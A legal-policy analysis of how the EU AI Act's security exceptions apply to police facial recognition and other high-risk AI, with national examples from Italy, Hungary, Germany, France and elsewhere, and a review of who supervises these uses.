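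Article 10 also allows clubs and event organisers to install and maintain the cameras at their own expense and lend them free of charge to the police, who then have exclusive control of them. The interior ministry is responsible for the data and may carry out a single impact assessment for all similar systems, although a concert hall and a political rally pose different risks. Data that police copy into a case file follows the general storage periods for police data instead of the seven-day limit.

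### What the government changed, and how it defended the rest

The government's amendments met the strongest objection to Article 10 and some objections to the databases, but left the prosecutor in charge of preventive searches and did not define the exception to deletion. According to Il Post, they also kept the oral procedure for urgent cases, which the submission to the lower house also criticised. The submission discussed a yearly report to parliament on how police use the systems and how this affects people's rights. Antigone, an association that campaigns for rights in the criminal justice system, wanted the decree to refer expressly to the Council of Europe's data protection convention.

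Sisto defended the final version by saying that nothing was left to the machine, that AI only serves the investigators, and that the judicial authorities always have to examine its use. His claim about the machine has support in the draft, which forbids police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match under Article 10 and requires qualified staff to review results before police use them in measures that affect people. His claim about the judicial authorities fits Article 8 and the criminal procedure rules, but not Article 10 as it stood in June, which made a police officer alone responsible.

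The president of the Garante, Pasquale Stanzione, told the press that face recognition was valuable for investigations if police used it in a limited way and with safeguards, but that it must not become a means of mass surveillance.

Much of the decree's effect depends on rules that ministers write later. Under the June draft, the interior minister, with the justice minister, sets the minimum accuracy of live systems, the checks for discriminatory errors and the technical information that police must attach to a request. Another decree by the interior minister, due within three months of the law entering into force, covers the databases for Article 10. If the deadline is unchanged, it expires at the end of December 2026. The ministers must consult the Garante but do not need its consent.

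An Italian ministerial decree binds the police, unlike the policy document that British judges rejected in the immigration cases, but ministers can change it without a vote in parliament. To decide whether a search is proportionate, a judge needs to know how often the software is wrong, and the legislation itself does not limit the error rate.

### Italy's rules compared with the AI Act

The table compares the Act's conditions with the June draft, and notes the changes that the press reported in August and September.

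| AI Act | Italian rule | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A national law must choose among the three aims | All three | Meets the Act |
| Suspects: Annex II offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | The same offences and threshold | As wide as the Act allows |
| Search for a specifically targeted person | Named suspects; for prevention, also "identifiable" people | Probably meets the Act if police have concrete evidence |
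| Limits on area and time | A defined area; 15 days, renewable | Meets the Act, though repeated renewals could defeat the limit |
| Approval by a court or independent authority | A judge in investigations; a prosecutor for prevention | Doubtful for the prosecutor |
| Urgent cases: request within 24 hours | Request to the prosecutor or judge within 24 hours | Meets the Act if the prosecutor counts as independent |
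| Delete everything if approval is refused | Delete, except what police lawfully acquired on another basis | Conflicts with the Act unless courts read the exception narrowly |
| Impact assessment before first use | Required | Meets the Act |
| Notify the data protection and market surveillance authorities of each use | Notify the Garante; a delay of up to six months for secrecy, and joint notices for similar uses | The market surveillance authority is missing, and joint notices may hide individual uses |
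| Later identification: approval, except to identify a suspect for the first time | No outside approval | Insufficient for further searches from December 2027 |

Where the decree conflicts with Article 5 of the AI Act, Italian courts must follow the Act. A defendant could therefore argue that police should have deleted a match despite the exception in Article 8. But because preventive matches cannot be used as evidence in a trial, the defendant may never learn that police found a match.

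### Hungary and the banned Pride march

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed Act III of 2025, which bans assemblies that break the country's prohibition on depicting or promoting homosexuality to minors. Its obvious target was the Budapest Pride march. Taking part in a banned assembly became a petty offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and the new rules allowed police to identify participants by facial recognition. Police send a picture to a state forensic institute, which compares it with a national collection of official photographs.

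The AI Act would not allow Hungary to use live facial recognition to identify people at a banned march, since attending one resembles no offence in Annex II and carries at most a fine. If police film the march and submit the pictures for identification later, looser rules will apply from December 2027, and Hungary would have to argue that a petty offence counts as a crime under those rules.

The Law Enforcement Directive already applies, and identifying a peaceful marcher to impose a small fine hardly seems strictly necessary. The facts are close to those of *Glukhin*, the Moscow underground case.

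Police did not apply the face recognition rule at the first opportunity. On 28 June 2025 more than 100,000 people joined the march, which the mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony, had declared a municipal event. In July police announced that they would not take action against the participants. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Karácsony with organising a banned assembly. Because the marchers were not fined, the courts had no marcher's case in which to examine the rule.

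### Germany's state laws

In Germany the federal states write most police law, while the federal parliament writes the rules for criminal investigations. Hesse amended its police act in December 2024 and began live recognition in the district around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. Police there need a judge's order and use the system to look for missing people, victims of abduction or trafficking, and people who pose a terrorist threat.

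Hesse has taken up two of the three aims for which the AI Act permits live facial recognition. It could hardly have added the third, searching for suspects in order to prosecute them, because that is a matter for the federal code of criminal procedure, which had no rule on live recognition at the start of 2026. For preventive searches, Hesse requires a judge's approval, while Italy requires only a prosecutor's. The Italian government can therefore hardly argue that preventive work is impossible under a judge's control.

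The federal debate has been about recorded pictures. In October 2024 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, blocked a law that would have let the federal police forces compare suspects' faces with pictures on the internet. The coalition that took office in 2025 planned a new attempt.

### France, Sweden, Ireland and states without a law

A 2023 French law allowed a trial of AI analysis of surveillance video for the 2024 Olympics. The software could detect events such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag, but the law expressly prohibited biometric identification, including face recognition. In June 2023 the Senate approved a bill for a three-year trial of face recognition in public places, including limited live use, but the National Assembly had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

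French police compare pictures of unknown offenders with photographs in their criminal records database under a 2012 decree, which the Council of State upheld in 2022. The decree authorizes only identification after the fact, so live recognition in France remained banned under the AI Act.

Sweden's government proposed in 2025 to let police use live facial recognition within the limits of the AI Act. Ireland was more cautious. Its 2023 act on police recording devices gave officers body cameras without face recognition. In December 2023 the government published the outline of an amendment to allow face recognition searches of recorded material, but it had not become law by the end of 2025. Because Ireland is partly exempt from the AI Act's police rules, its own statute may matter more than Article 5 for some operations.

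In member states that have passed no law to use the exception, the ban in Article 5(1)(h) applies in full. Giannini and Tas found that the Netherlands had passed no such law as of December 2024. Czech police had used facial recognition cameras at Prague airport since 2018. They switched them off in August 2025, six months after the ban took effect, because no Czech law authorised the system as the AI Act requires.

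## Which other AI Act rules give way to public interest or security?

Police need a national law before they may use live face recognition, but several other duties in the AI Act are easier to set aside. Officers can start using a high-risk system before anyone has checked it, a state can drop the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, and an AI undercover agent need not reveal that it is an AI. The Act sets detailed conditions for the two clauses that let companies and public bodies use more personal data, but most of its security clauses require only that a law allow the exception, with little detail on what that law must contain.

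| Article | What falls away | On what condition | Who gives the condition its content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4a (formerly 10(5)) | The GDPR's ban on using sensitive data | Strict necessity for correcting bias, and six safeguards | EU lawmakers | 27 July 2026 |
| 59 | The GDPR's limits on reusing data for a new purpose | A substantial public interest in one of five areas, within a supervised test scheme | EU lawmakers and the supervising authority; for police, a specific law | 2 August 2026 |
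| 46 | The check before a high-risk system goes into use | Exceptional reasons, such as public security | The market surveillance authority, subject to the Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| 14(5) | The second person who confirms a biometric match | A law that treats the check as disproportionate | National parliaments or EU lawmakers | 2 December 2027 |
| 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | A law that allows the use against crime | National parliaments or EU lawmakers | 2 August 2026 |
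| 86(2) | Explaining a decision that relied on AI | An exception in EU or national law | National parliaments or EU lawmakers | 2 August 2026 |
| 5(1)(g) | The ban on inferring race or beliefs from biometric data | Lawfully acquired datasets, or law enforcement | Nobody in advance | 2 February 2025 |
| 5(1)(bb) | The ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material | A defence in national criminal law | National parliaments | 2 December 2026 |

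### Sensitive data for finding bias

A company has to know which applicants are disabled to check whether its recruitment software rejects too many of them. That is health data, which the GDPR generally forbids it to use. In 2024, EU lawmakers addressed this problem with Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which allowed providers of high-risk systems (the companies or public bodies that develop them) to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Recital 70, in the text adopted by the Council of the EU, describes this as a matter of substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR.

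The 2026 omnibus replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. In the preamble, the European Union argues that bias can also come from how a customer uses a system, and can occur in systems that are not high-risk, such as software that scores applications for public permits. Article 4a therefore also covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and providers of all AI systems and models, not only high-risk systems. It also applies earlier than Article 10(5), which would have started with the other high-risk requirements in December 2027, too late for providers who need the data to prepare for them.

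Anyone using sensitive data under Article 4a must meet six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. The organisation must put technical limits on re-use and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. It must also control and document access, keep the data from other parties, delete it after correcting the bias or when the storage period ends, and record why it needed sensitive data. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may use sensitive data only to address bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination.

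The rule against sharing could make bias harder to correct. Suppose a city finds that its permit software scores applicants from one ethnic group too low. Usually only the vendor can retrain the software, but on a literal reading the city may not send the vendor the data that revealed the problem. The vendor would have to reproduce the error with its own data.

The European Commission's proposal presented the wider rule as a way to make it easier to comply with data protection law. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded in January 2026 that processing under the rule should remain strictly necessary and be clearly limited in scope. The final text requires strict necessity from everyone who uses the rule, but its scope is still very wide.

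### Whether the Act is a sufficient legal basis

Under the GDPR, an organisation that uses sensitive data needs both an exception from the ban in Article 9 and a lawful basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data. The 2024 version of the AI Act did not make clear whether it supplied even the exception. Its conditions for using such data applied "in addition to" the GDPR, which could mean that a provider also had to rely on a national law on substantial public interest. Recital 63 states that the Act provides no legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically says so.

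Lawmakers have now largely settled this part of the dispute. The preamble to the omnibus, though not binding, describes the rule as a legal basis that complies with Article 9(2)(g). The binding text of the amended Article 2(7) lists Article 4a as one of two exceptions to the principle that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR.

Some users will still have trouble finding a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Once the high-risk requirements apply, providers of those systems will have a legal duty to look for bias, which gives them a lawful basis. Article 4a expressly creates no such duty for anyone else. A private company could rely on its legitimate interests instead, but the GDPR does not let public authorities do so when they perform their tasks. The city with the biased permit software may therefore still need a national or local rule that makes testing the software part of its job.

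The preamble also links Article 4a to Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, so the Act can serve as the law that police need to process sensitive data such as ethnicity. A police force could then test its face recognition software for errors that affect one ethnic group more than others, even if its parliament has passed no law on such tests. In 2020, a court ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had not made such checks.

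### Old data in new test schemes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company or public body develops and tests an AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with a supervising authority. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Article 59 lets participants use personal data that was lawfully collected for another purpose. For example, they could use old hospital scans to train software that detects tumours.

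The European Commission's *Article 59*, the official online text, requires the project to safeguard a substantial public interest in public safety and health, the environment, energy sustainability, transport and critical infrastructure, or the efficiency and quality of public administration. That last area could include almost any software that a government buys, so the limit depends mostly on the word "substantial", which the Act does not define here either. In practice, the authority that agrees the test plan will interpret the word project by project.

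The other conditions are more exact. The data must be necessary to meet one of the requirements for high-risk systems, where anonymised or synthetic data would not work. Participants must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it when they leave the scheme. They must not use the tests to make decisions about the people whose data they use.

Recital 140 states that the Act should supply the legal basis for this reuse. But under Article 59(3), if a national law allows medical records to be used only for purposes it names, that law prevails and the hospital cannot rely on Article 59. The paragraph also preserves "any other legal basis" in data protection law, so a company that already has one can process the data in a sandbox without meeting the conditions in Article 59.

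For police, Article 59(2) requires a specific EU or national law as well as all the other conditions, so a police force in a country without such a law can join a sandbox but cannot bring case files into it. Europol, the EU's police agency, has a legal basis for some research with personal data in its own founding regulation. According to *Automating Authority*, a report by Statewatch, which monitors policing and border policy, Europol planned a sandbox with two areas, including one where staff could test algorithms on "a live, operational dataset containing personal data".

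The authorities must publish a short summary of each project, but can leave out sensitive operational data about police, border, immigration and asylum work. The Act defines such data as information about criminal offences whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. An asylum office that tests software for sorting applications would rarely hold such data, so it should normally have to publish a full summary.

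### Use before the conformity check

A high-risk system must normally pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses it. *Article 46* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets a market surveillance authority allow a system into use on its country's territory while the assessment is still under way. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. EU law on medical devices has a similar rule.

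The authority may agree only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements, so the user formally skips only the assessment procedure. To reach that conclusion, the authority would probably need much of the evidence that the assessment is supposed to produce.

Police and civil protection authorities can act even sooner. In an emergency they may start using the system and ask for authorisation "during or after the use without undue delay". A rescue service could, for example, use new software to rank emergency calls on the night of an earthquake. Article 46 sets no deadline in hours, whereas police who start live face recognition without approval must request it within 24 hours. If authorisation under Article 46 is refused, the police or civil protection authority must stop using the system at once and discard the results. Article 46 has no rule on decisions that officers have already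 based on those results, such as an arrest.

The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 days, the Act treats an ordinary authorisation as justified. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. The notice does not have to contain sensitive operational data about police work, so other governments may have to judge a police system from an incomplete description. They also have no definition of "exceptional reasons of public security" to apply. The omnibus did not postpone Article 46, but the article has no effect until the requirements it lifts start to apply in December 2027.

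### One person instead of two

The European Commission's *Article 14* bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether a traveller is the person in the passport. Police, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate".

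Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, bases the two-person check on the serious consequences of a wrong match and states that the check should not be an unnecessary burden. The two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. An officer alone at a small border crossing could therefore send the picture to a colleague at headquarters, which makes it hard to argue that the check is disproportionate in general.

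Article 14(5) doesn't define when the two-person check is disproportionate, and it doesn't require the law to limit the waiver to certain crossings, hours or types of decision. A parliament could waive the check for all its police in one sentence. The law would still have to satisfy the Charter, and the Court of Justice has rejected rules on police data that leave no room to assess the individual case. A person wrongly arrested after only one officer confirmed the match could challenge the law on that ground, but only after the arrest.

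### AI that need not identify itself

Article 50 has four main disclosure duties, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces. Each has an exception for fighting crime, but the wording varies.

| Duty | Who has it | Exception for fighting crime |
|---|---|---|
| Design a system so that people know they are interacting with AI | Provider | If authorised by law, with safeguards for other people's rights; not for tools that the public uses to report crime |
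| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Provider | If authorised by law |
| Tell people that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is analysing them | Deployer | If "permitted by law", with safeguards |
| Disclose deep fakes, and AI-written texts on matters of public interest | Deployer | If authorised by law |

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) two weeks before these obligations took effect. In the exception to the duty to identify a chatbot, the Commission interprets "authorised by law" as requiring a law that clearly specifies the purposes and circumstances of use and provides safeguards for other people. The law need not mention any particular AI system, as long as the system's use falls within the activity it authorises. Public authorities other than the police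 can also rely on the exception if a law gives them the task of fighting crime.

One of the Commission's examples is an AI undercover agent. A government could argue that its law on undercover officers already covers software posing as a buyer in a drug dealers' chat group. But the software could talk to thousands of people at once, most of them innocent, far more than an officer with a handful of false identities could. A law written for officers may have no safeguards suited to that scale, in which case it would not meet the Commission's own standard.

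The exception depends on how an authority uses the system. If police use the same chatbot to chat with suspects and to answer questions from the public, it must tell the public that it is an AI. AI systems on police websites and hotlines where people report crimes are never exempt. The exception also does not change the rules of evidence, so a defendant may learn in court that the supposed drug buyer was a chatbot.

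Article 50 has no exception for migration control, so a border guard who uses emotion recognition to judge whether a visa applicant is lying has to inform the applicant, unless the aim is to detect a crime such as people smuggling. The use is lawful under the Act, which prohibits emotion recognition only at work and in education.

### Decisions without an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly and adversely affects them. The organisation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027.

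Under Article 86(2), the right to an explanation gives way wherever EU or national law contains an exception that complies with EU law. The clause does not list permitted aims, so a government need not invoke security. It does not require anything like the eight items that Article 23(2) of the GDPR requires in a law restricting data rights. But if the exception also restricts the GDPR's right of access, the law must meet Article 23. The British government lost the immigration cases because its exemption did not meet that requirement.

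### Exceptions inside two of the bans

Article 5(1)(g) prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. In the version in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

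Taken alone, those last words would let police sort faces by apparent race or religion. Recital 30 supports a much narrower reading, with the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. Under that reading, detectives whose witness saw a red-haired man could filter their photographs for red hair, but could not ask software which of the men is Muslim. The narrow reading is more convincing, because the article prohibits inferring beliefs from faces. But the exception needs no national law or approval, so police can act on the broad reading until somebody stops them. The strict necessity test in the Law Enforcement Directive applies under either reading.

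The ban in Article 5(1)(g) does not cover nationality. Statewatch reports that the EU Asylum Agency is developing a tool to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from the way they speak. Such a tool would probably count as high-risk.

The new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which protects people who have a lawful reason to handle such material. The omnibus preamble mentions authorities investigating crime and specialists testing whether an AI system can be made to produce the images. Each country's criminal law therefore determines how far police may go in creating such images, for instance to enter a closed forum.

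### Three exceptions at a ferry terminal

Suppose in 2028, a month after a terrorist attack, a border agency wants to scan passengers in a ferry terminal to find people under an entry ban. Because the agency is enforcing immigration rules rather than criminal law, the ban on live police recognition does not apply, but the software is high-risk.

The assessment of the software will take months, so the agency obtains an authorisation under Article 46 in the meantime. The market surveillance authority has to decide that the software meets the requirements, with little evidence beyond the vendor's own tests. The emergency route is open only to law enforcement and civil protection authorities, so the agency cannot use it. For the same reason, the agency should not be able to keep operational details out of the notice to other governments.

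The country's border act, passed two years earlier, declares the second check disproportionate for all border controls, so one officer decides whether each match is right. Suppose 20,000 passengers pass through each day, the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, and an officer misses one wrong match in ten. The agency would then wrongly stop someone every five days on average. If a second officer of equal skill checked independently, it would happen every 50 days.

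One of the people stopped is a man the software has mistaken for somebody else. The officer assumes he is travelling under a false name and turns him back. When the man asks for an explanation, the agency refuses under a national law that protects border control methods, as Article 86(2) allows. He still receives some reasons and can appeal, because the EU's border code requires both. But he may not learn that software compared his face with a photograph, how similar it rated the two, or how often it is wrong.

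Each exception looks less serious if the other safeguards are in place. Parliament may have thought one officer sufficient because it expected tested software, and the man could have exposed the officer's mistake if he had known about the match. The case against a second check depends on an error rate of one in 10,000, which nobody has verified. The Act does not require the authority that authorises the software to consider the other two exceptions. Someone is most likely to notice the combination in the agency's own fundamental rights impact assessment, which has to describe human oversight and complaint procedures.

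### Criticism and the governments' reasons

Statewatch argues that the Act mainly helps police and border agencies to use more AI with "extremely limited" accountability. Apart from the clauses above, it objects that companies have room to decide that their own systems are not high-risk, and that the EU's large policing and migration databases have what it calls a total exemption until 2030. The exemption is not total, since the bans in Article 5 already apply to those databases. But the delay affects many people, because the EU is building tools to profile travellers into the databases.

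In Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*, Caterina Rodelli of the digital rights group Access Now describes separate, weaker rules for police and migration authorities. The same article reports ECNL's complaint that the Act left too much to later guidelines and codes. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, blamed the Council for weakening the bans, but said that without the Act there would be no way to hold the AI industry accountable.

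Statewatch attributes part of the Act's text to police lobbying. In May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly asked for exemptions. An informal group of senior officers, the European Clearing Board, also lobbied privately. A document that Statewatch obtained credits the group with "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and exceptions for law enforcement. This is the lobbyists' own account, so it may exaggerate their influence, but the final Act does contain exceptions of the kind they wanted.

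Governments also defended these exceptions publicly. When negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, the Council said that police had to be able to use AI in their vital work and keep sensitive operational data confidential. It cited the emergency procedure for using systems without a conformity assessment as an example, and said that the procedure came with a mechanism to protect fundamental rights.

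Confidentiality is a good reason for not telling a suspect that an online contact is a machine, but it cannot justify dropping the second check on a biometric match, because the suspect never sees that check. The only argument for dropping it is the burden on staff, which recital 73 keeps small. The need for speed after an earthquake or an attack justifies the emergency route in Article 46, but not the lack of a deadline for requesting authorisation.

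ECNL's complaint about missing guidance is now partly out of date, since the Commission has published guidelines on the bans and the transparency duties. Article 96 also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. It does not specifically require guidelines on Article 46 or Article 86, so market surveillance authorities, parliaments and courts may have to work out the exceptions in those articles without them.

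## Who can check how an exception is used?

Data protection authorities, courts and the European Commission can all check how a state uses an exception, but most checks start only when someone complains. People know when a ministry refuses to show them their file, but they rarely find out that police face recognition software has compared their faces, so complaints are a poor check on its use. The AI Act therefore relies on supervisors and annual reports. Six member states had not named any supervisor by June 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published any of the annual reports.

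### Opinions on draft laws

Article 36(4) of the GDPR requires a government to consult the national data protection authority while it prepares a law, or a regulation based on a law, that concerns the use of personal data. Article 28 of the Law Enforcement Directive imposes a similar duty for police data. The authority can also send parliament an opinion on its own initiative.

A government must consult its data protection regulator but need not follow the advice, and Article 36(4) of the GDPR sets no penalty for skipping the consultation. Italy's government did not meet one of the conditions that the Garante, the country's data protection regulator, set for the facial recognition decree. The British government introduced its second immigration exemption despite the regulator's warning, and the High Court found it unlawful 14 months later.

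A data protection authority has more power over a single system than over a law. Police must consult it before they use certain high-risk systems, and it can forbid the use. Italy's authority, the Garante, blocked the SARI Real Time cameras in 2021 because no law authorised them. Once parliament passes such a law, the authority has to argue that the law, or the way police apply it, breaches EU law.

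### Complaints, national courts and the Court of Justice

People who think an organisation has misused their data can complain to the data protection authority free of charge. Under the GDPR they can sue the authority if they hear nothing from it within three months, and they can also sue the organisation directly.

The authority can order a ministry to stop using data, but it cannot annul the statute the ministry relies on. It should still refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with directly applicable EU law. In 2018 the Court of Justice confirmed that public bodies other than courts have this duty, in a case about an Irish tribunal that handled complaints about the maximum age for police recruits.

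The parties to a lawsuit can ask the national court to refer a question to the Court of Justice, but the judge decides whether to refer it. The procedure is also slow. In the Bulgarian case about police records, the Court gave its second answer more than three years after police had asked V.S. for her fingerprints.

### Infringement proceedings

The European Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaching EU law. Under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it first sends the state a formal letter and then a reasoned opinion. If the state loses and ignores the judgment, the Court can impose financial penalties. Nobody can force the Commission to bring a case. Another member state can sue instead, but this is rare.

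The Commission has won one such case concerning the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data. Poland required judges to declare their membership of associations and any past membership of a political party, and published the declarations online. The Commission sued mainly to protect the independence of the courts, but it also relied on the GDPR. In June 2023, the Court of Justice held in Case C-204/21 that the Polish rules breached Article 9(1) of the GDPR, among other provisions. It did not accept that publication was necessary to protect judges' impartiality.

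The Commission does not appear to have sued any state over a restriction under Article 23, although its own study found that few national laws contained the safeguards listed there. It is easier to prove that a law is missing than that it is too vague. In February 2021 the Court ordered Spain to pay €15 million for failing to transpose the Law Enforcement Directive. The European Parliament's resolution *Situation of fundamental rights in the European Union in 2024 and 2025* (2026), adopted by 328 votes to 199, urged the Commission to launch infringement procedures where needed.

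### Hungary's suspension of data rights in 2020

On 4 May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Hungarian government suspended several GDPR rights by decree. Organisations that used personal data to fight the virus did not have to act on requests to see, correct or erase it until the state of emergency ended, and the emergency had no set end date. The decree also covered requests people had already made.

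The decree also postponed the means of challenging it. According to CMS Law-Now's *Hungarian government overwrites the GDPR in its COVID-19 state of emergency decree* (2020), the data protection authority and the courts could not start proceedings until the day after the emergency ended, even if someone complained earlier.

Agence Europe's *EDPB closely reviewing Hungarian data protection measures* reports that the EDPB asked the Hungarian data protection authority whether Hungary's limits on GDPR rights were necessary and proportionate. Three civil rights organisations wanted the EDPB to do more, and in *Hungarian govt’s decision to limit GDPR rights is disproportionate and unjustified*, Massé, Szabó and Dénes called on it to advise the Commission on infringement proceedings.

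The EDPB replied in two documents. One, its *Statement on restrictions on data subject rights*, adopted on 2 June 2020, says that a pandemic alone does not justify every restriction, and that "Data subject rights can be restricted but not denied." It adds that suspending them without a clear time limit would amount to a blanket suspension and violate the essence of the right. The statement describes the Hungarian decree but does not expressly declare it unlawful, though a decree with no end date fails this test.

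The next day, the EDPB (2020) wrote to the three organisations that it did not have the powers of a national authority or the Commission. It referred them to the Hungarian authority and the courts, and said that legal action against a member state was a matter for the Commission.

The Commission was monitoring the situation closely, according to Mondaq's *Hungary suspends data subjects' rights under the GDPR*, but it does not appear to have opened proceedings over the decree. Hungary ended the emergency on 18 June 2020, and the suspension ended with it after about six weeks. Infringement proceedings usually take much longer, since a state often gets two months to answer the first letter. A Hungarian court could have acted sooner, but only by refusing to apply the part of the decree that postponed the court's own proceedings. The EDPB later included the requirement for a clear time limit in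 its guidelines on Article 23.

### Who supervises police AI

The market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act are often product safety regulators. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* includes a Greek recycling agency in its count. For police systems, Article 74(8), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, requires states to choose a more independent supervisor, either a data protection authority or another body that meets the independence conditions of the Law Enforcement Directive. The same rule covers high-risk AI in border control, asylum, the courts and elections.

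The supervisor can demand full access to a vendor's documentation and training data. It can see the source code only if this is necessary to check the system and other tests have not been enough. It may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity, so it cannot overrule a judge who approves a live search.

The EDPB (2024) recommended data protection authorities for this role. The Law Enforcement Directive already gives them access to all the personal data that police process and to any other information they need for their tasks, and the AI Act leaves those powers intact. A different supervisor would have only the access that the AI Act grants.

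States had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but many were late. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. A later copy of the list, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, names Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, with decisions still pending in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. By 17 June, according to the tracker on artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that test AI systems. Twelve had done so in part, and six had named none. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* shows that Germany also had a contact point by July.

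A country's contact point may not be the body that supervises the police. Italy's is the national cybersecurity agency, but the Garante supervises high-risk AI in policing, borders, justice and democratic processes, according to noze. If the Garante acts as both data protection and market surveillance authority for police systems, a single notice to it may satisfy the duty to notify both authorities of each live search. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland divided supervision among some 15 authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of 14 national plans, found that most states gave data protection authorities a role, but some left them out. As of December 2026, no complete public list of the bodies that supervise police AI appears to exist.

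The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the rules on enforcing the AI Act's bans started to apply only on 2 August 2026. For the first 18 months of the ban on live face recognition, people had to rely on data protection authorities and courts. The Commission can take a state to court for failing to name a supervisor. If a state allows live searches by law but has no supervisor, its police cannot send the notices that Article 5 requires.

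### What supervisors and the public can see

The AI Act gives each body a different view of a live police search.

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The court or authority that approves the search | The police's reasoned request and the evidence for it |
| Market surveillance and data protection authorities | A notice of each use, without sensitive operational data |
| European Commission | Annual reports from both authorities; access to the non-public register |
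| Bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documents on request, through the market surveillance authority |
| The public | The Commission's annual report, based on aggregated data |
| People whose faces the software compares | Nothing under Article 5 |

Only the Commission and the supervisors chosen under Article 74(8) can see the non-public part of the EU database. If a state chooses a supervisor other than its data protection authority, the data protection authority has no access. The entries are also shorter than public ones, since Article 49(4), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, does not require a description of the data a system uses and how it works. Police also do not have to enter the impact assessment summaries that other public bodies must provide.

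The national annual reports need not show much more than the number of decisions on police requests and their results. The Commission's report must not contain sensitive operational data, and Article 5(7) does not specify whether it must give figures for each country. Italians could not learn anything about their own police from a single EU total. The Commission could use its template for the national reports to ask for more, such as the number of false matches.

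Police cannot treat every search as secret. A search for a confused patient who has left a hospital would hardly produce any sensitive operational data, because there are no criminal proceedings to protect.

Article 5 sets no date for the Commission's first report on live identification, and no such report appears to have come out by December 2026. The May 2026 report is a separate one on whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Most member states that took part in the discussion saw no need to change the bans, partly because they had little practical experience of them. Market surveillance authorities must also report to the Commission every year on any prohibited practices they find, but Article 74 does not require anyone to publish those reports.

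Ombudsmen, equality bodies and similar institutions can see documents under Article 77. CMS counts 208 such institutions, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Since the omnibus, they have to send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the police or the vendor if necessary. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. According to the adopted preamble, they keep any power they have under other laws to question an authority directly. If a state has not named a market surveillance authority, an ombudsman without such a power has no authority to send a request to.

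Article 78 keeps what supervisors learn confidential, partly to protect public and national security. If a police force develops its own system, the technical documentation stays on police premises. The supervisor can see it immediately or get a copy, but only through staff with security clearance. If disclosure would endanger security, information that supervisors share in confidence about police or border systems can be disclosed only after consulting the authority that supplied it and the user of the system.

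Statewatch argues that this secrecy makes abuse more likely to go unpunished, and that parts of the AI Act clash with the powers of independent supervisors. It expects substantial litigation. The clash is less serious where a data protection authority supervises the police, because the authority can still use its powers under the Law Enforcement Directive. However, the authority's findings may remain confidential, in which case the public has to trust that it has investigated.

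### When nobody mentions the match

Suppose the cameras at a railway station match a passenger with the photograph of a wanted man. Officers follow him, realise that he is someone else and let him board his train. He has no reason to complain because he does not know that anything has happened. If they arrest him instead, he may still not learn of the match.

The AI Act does not require police to tell him in either case. *Landeck*, the Austrian phone case, established a duty to inform people, which a court could extend to face recognition. But this would help the wanted man more than the passenger, because the authorisation concerns the person police are looking for.

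A person can ask the police what data they hold about him. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, police may refuse if an answer would obstruct an investigation or endanger security. He can then ask the data protection authority to check on his behalf, but it may tell him only that it has made the necessary checks. A Belgian man got such an answer after the state refused him security clearance for taking part in ten demonstrations. In November 2023 the Court of Justice held, in Case C-333/22, that he must be able to challenge the authority's conclusion in court.

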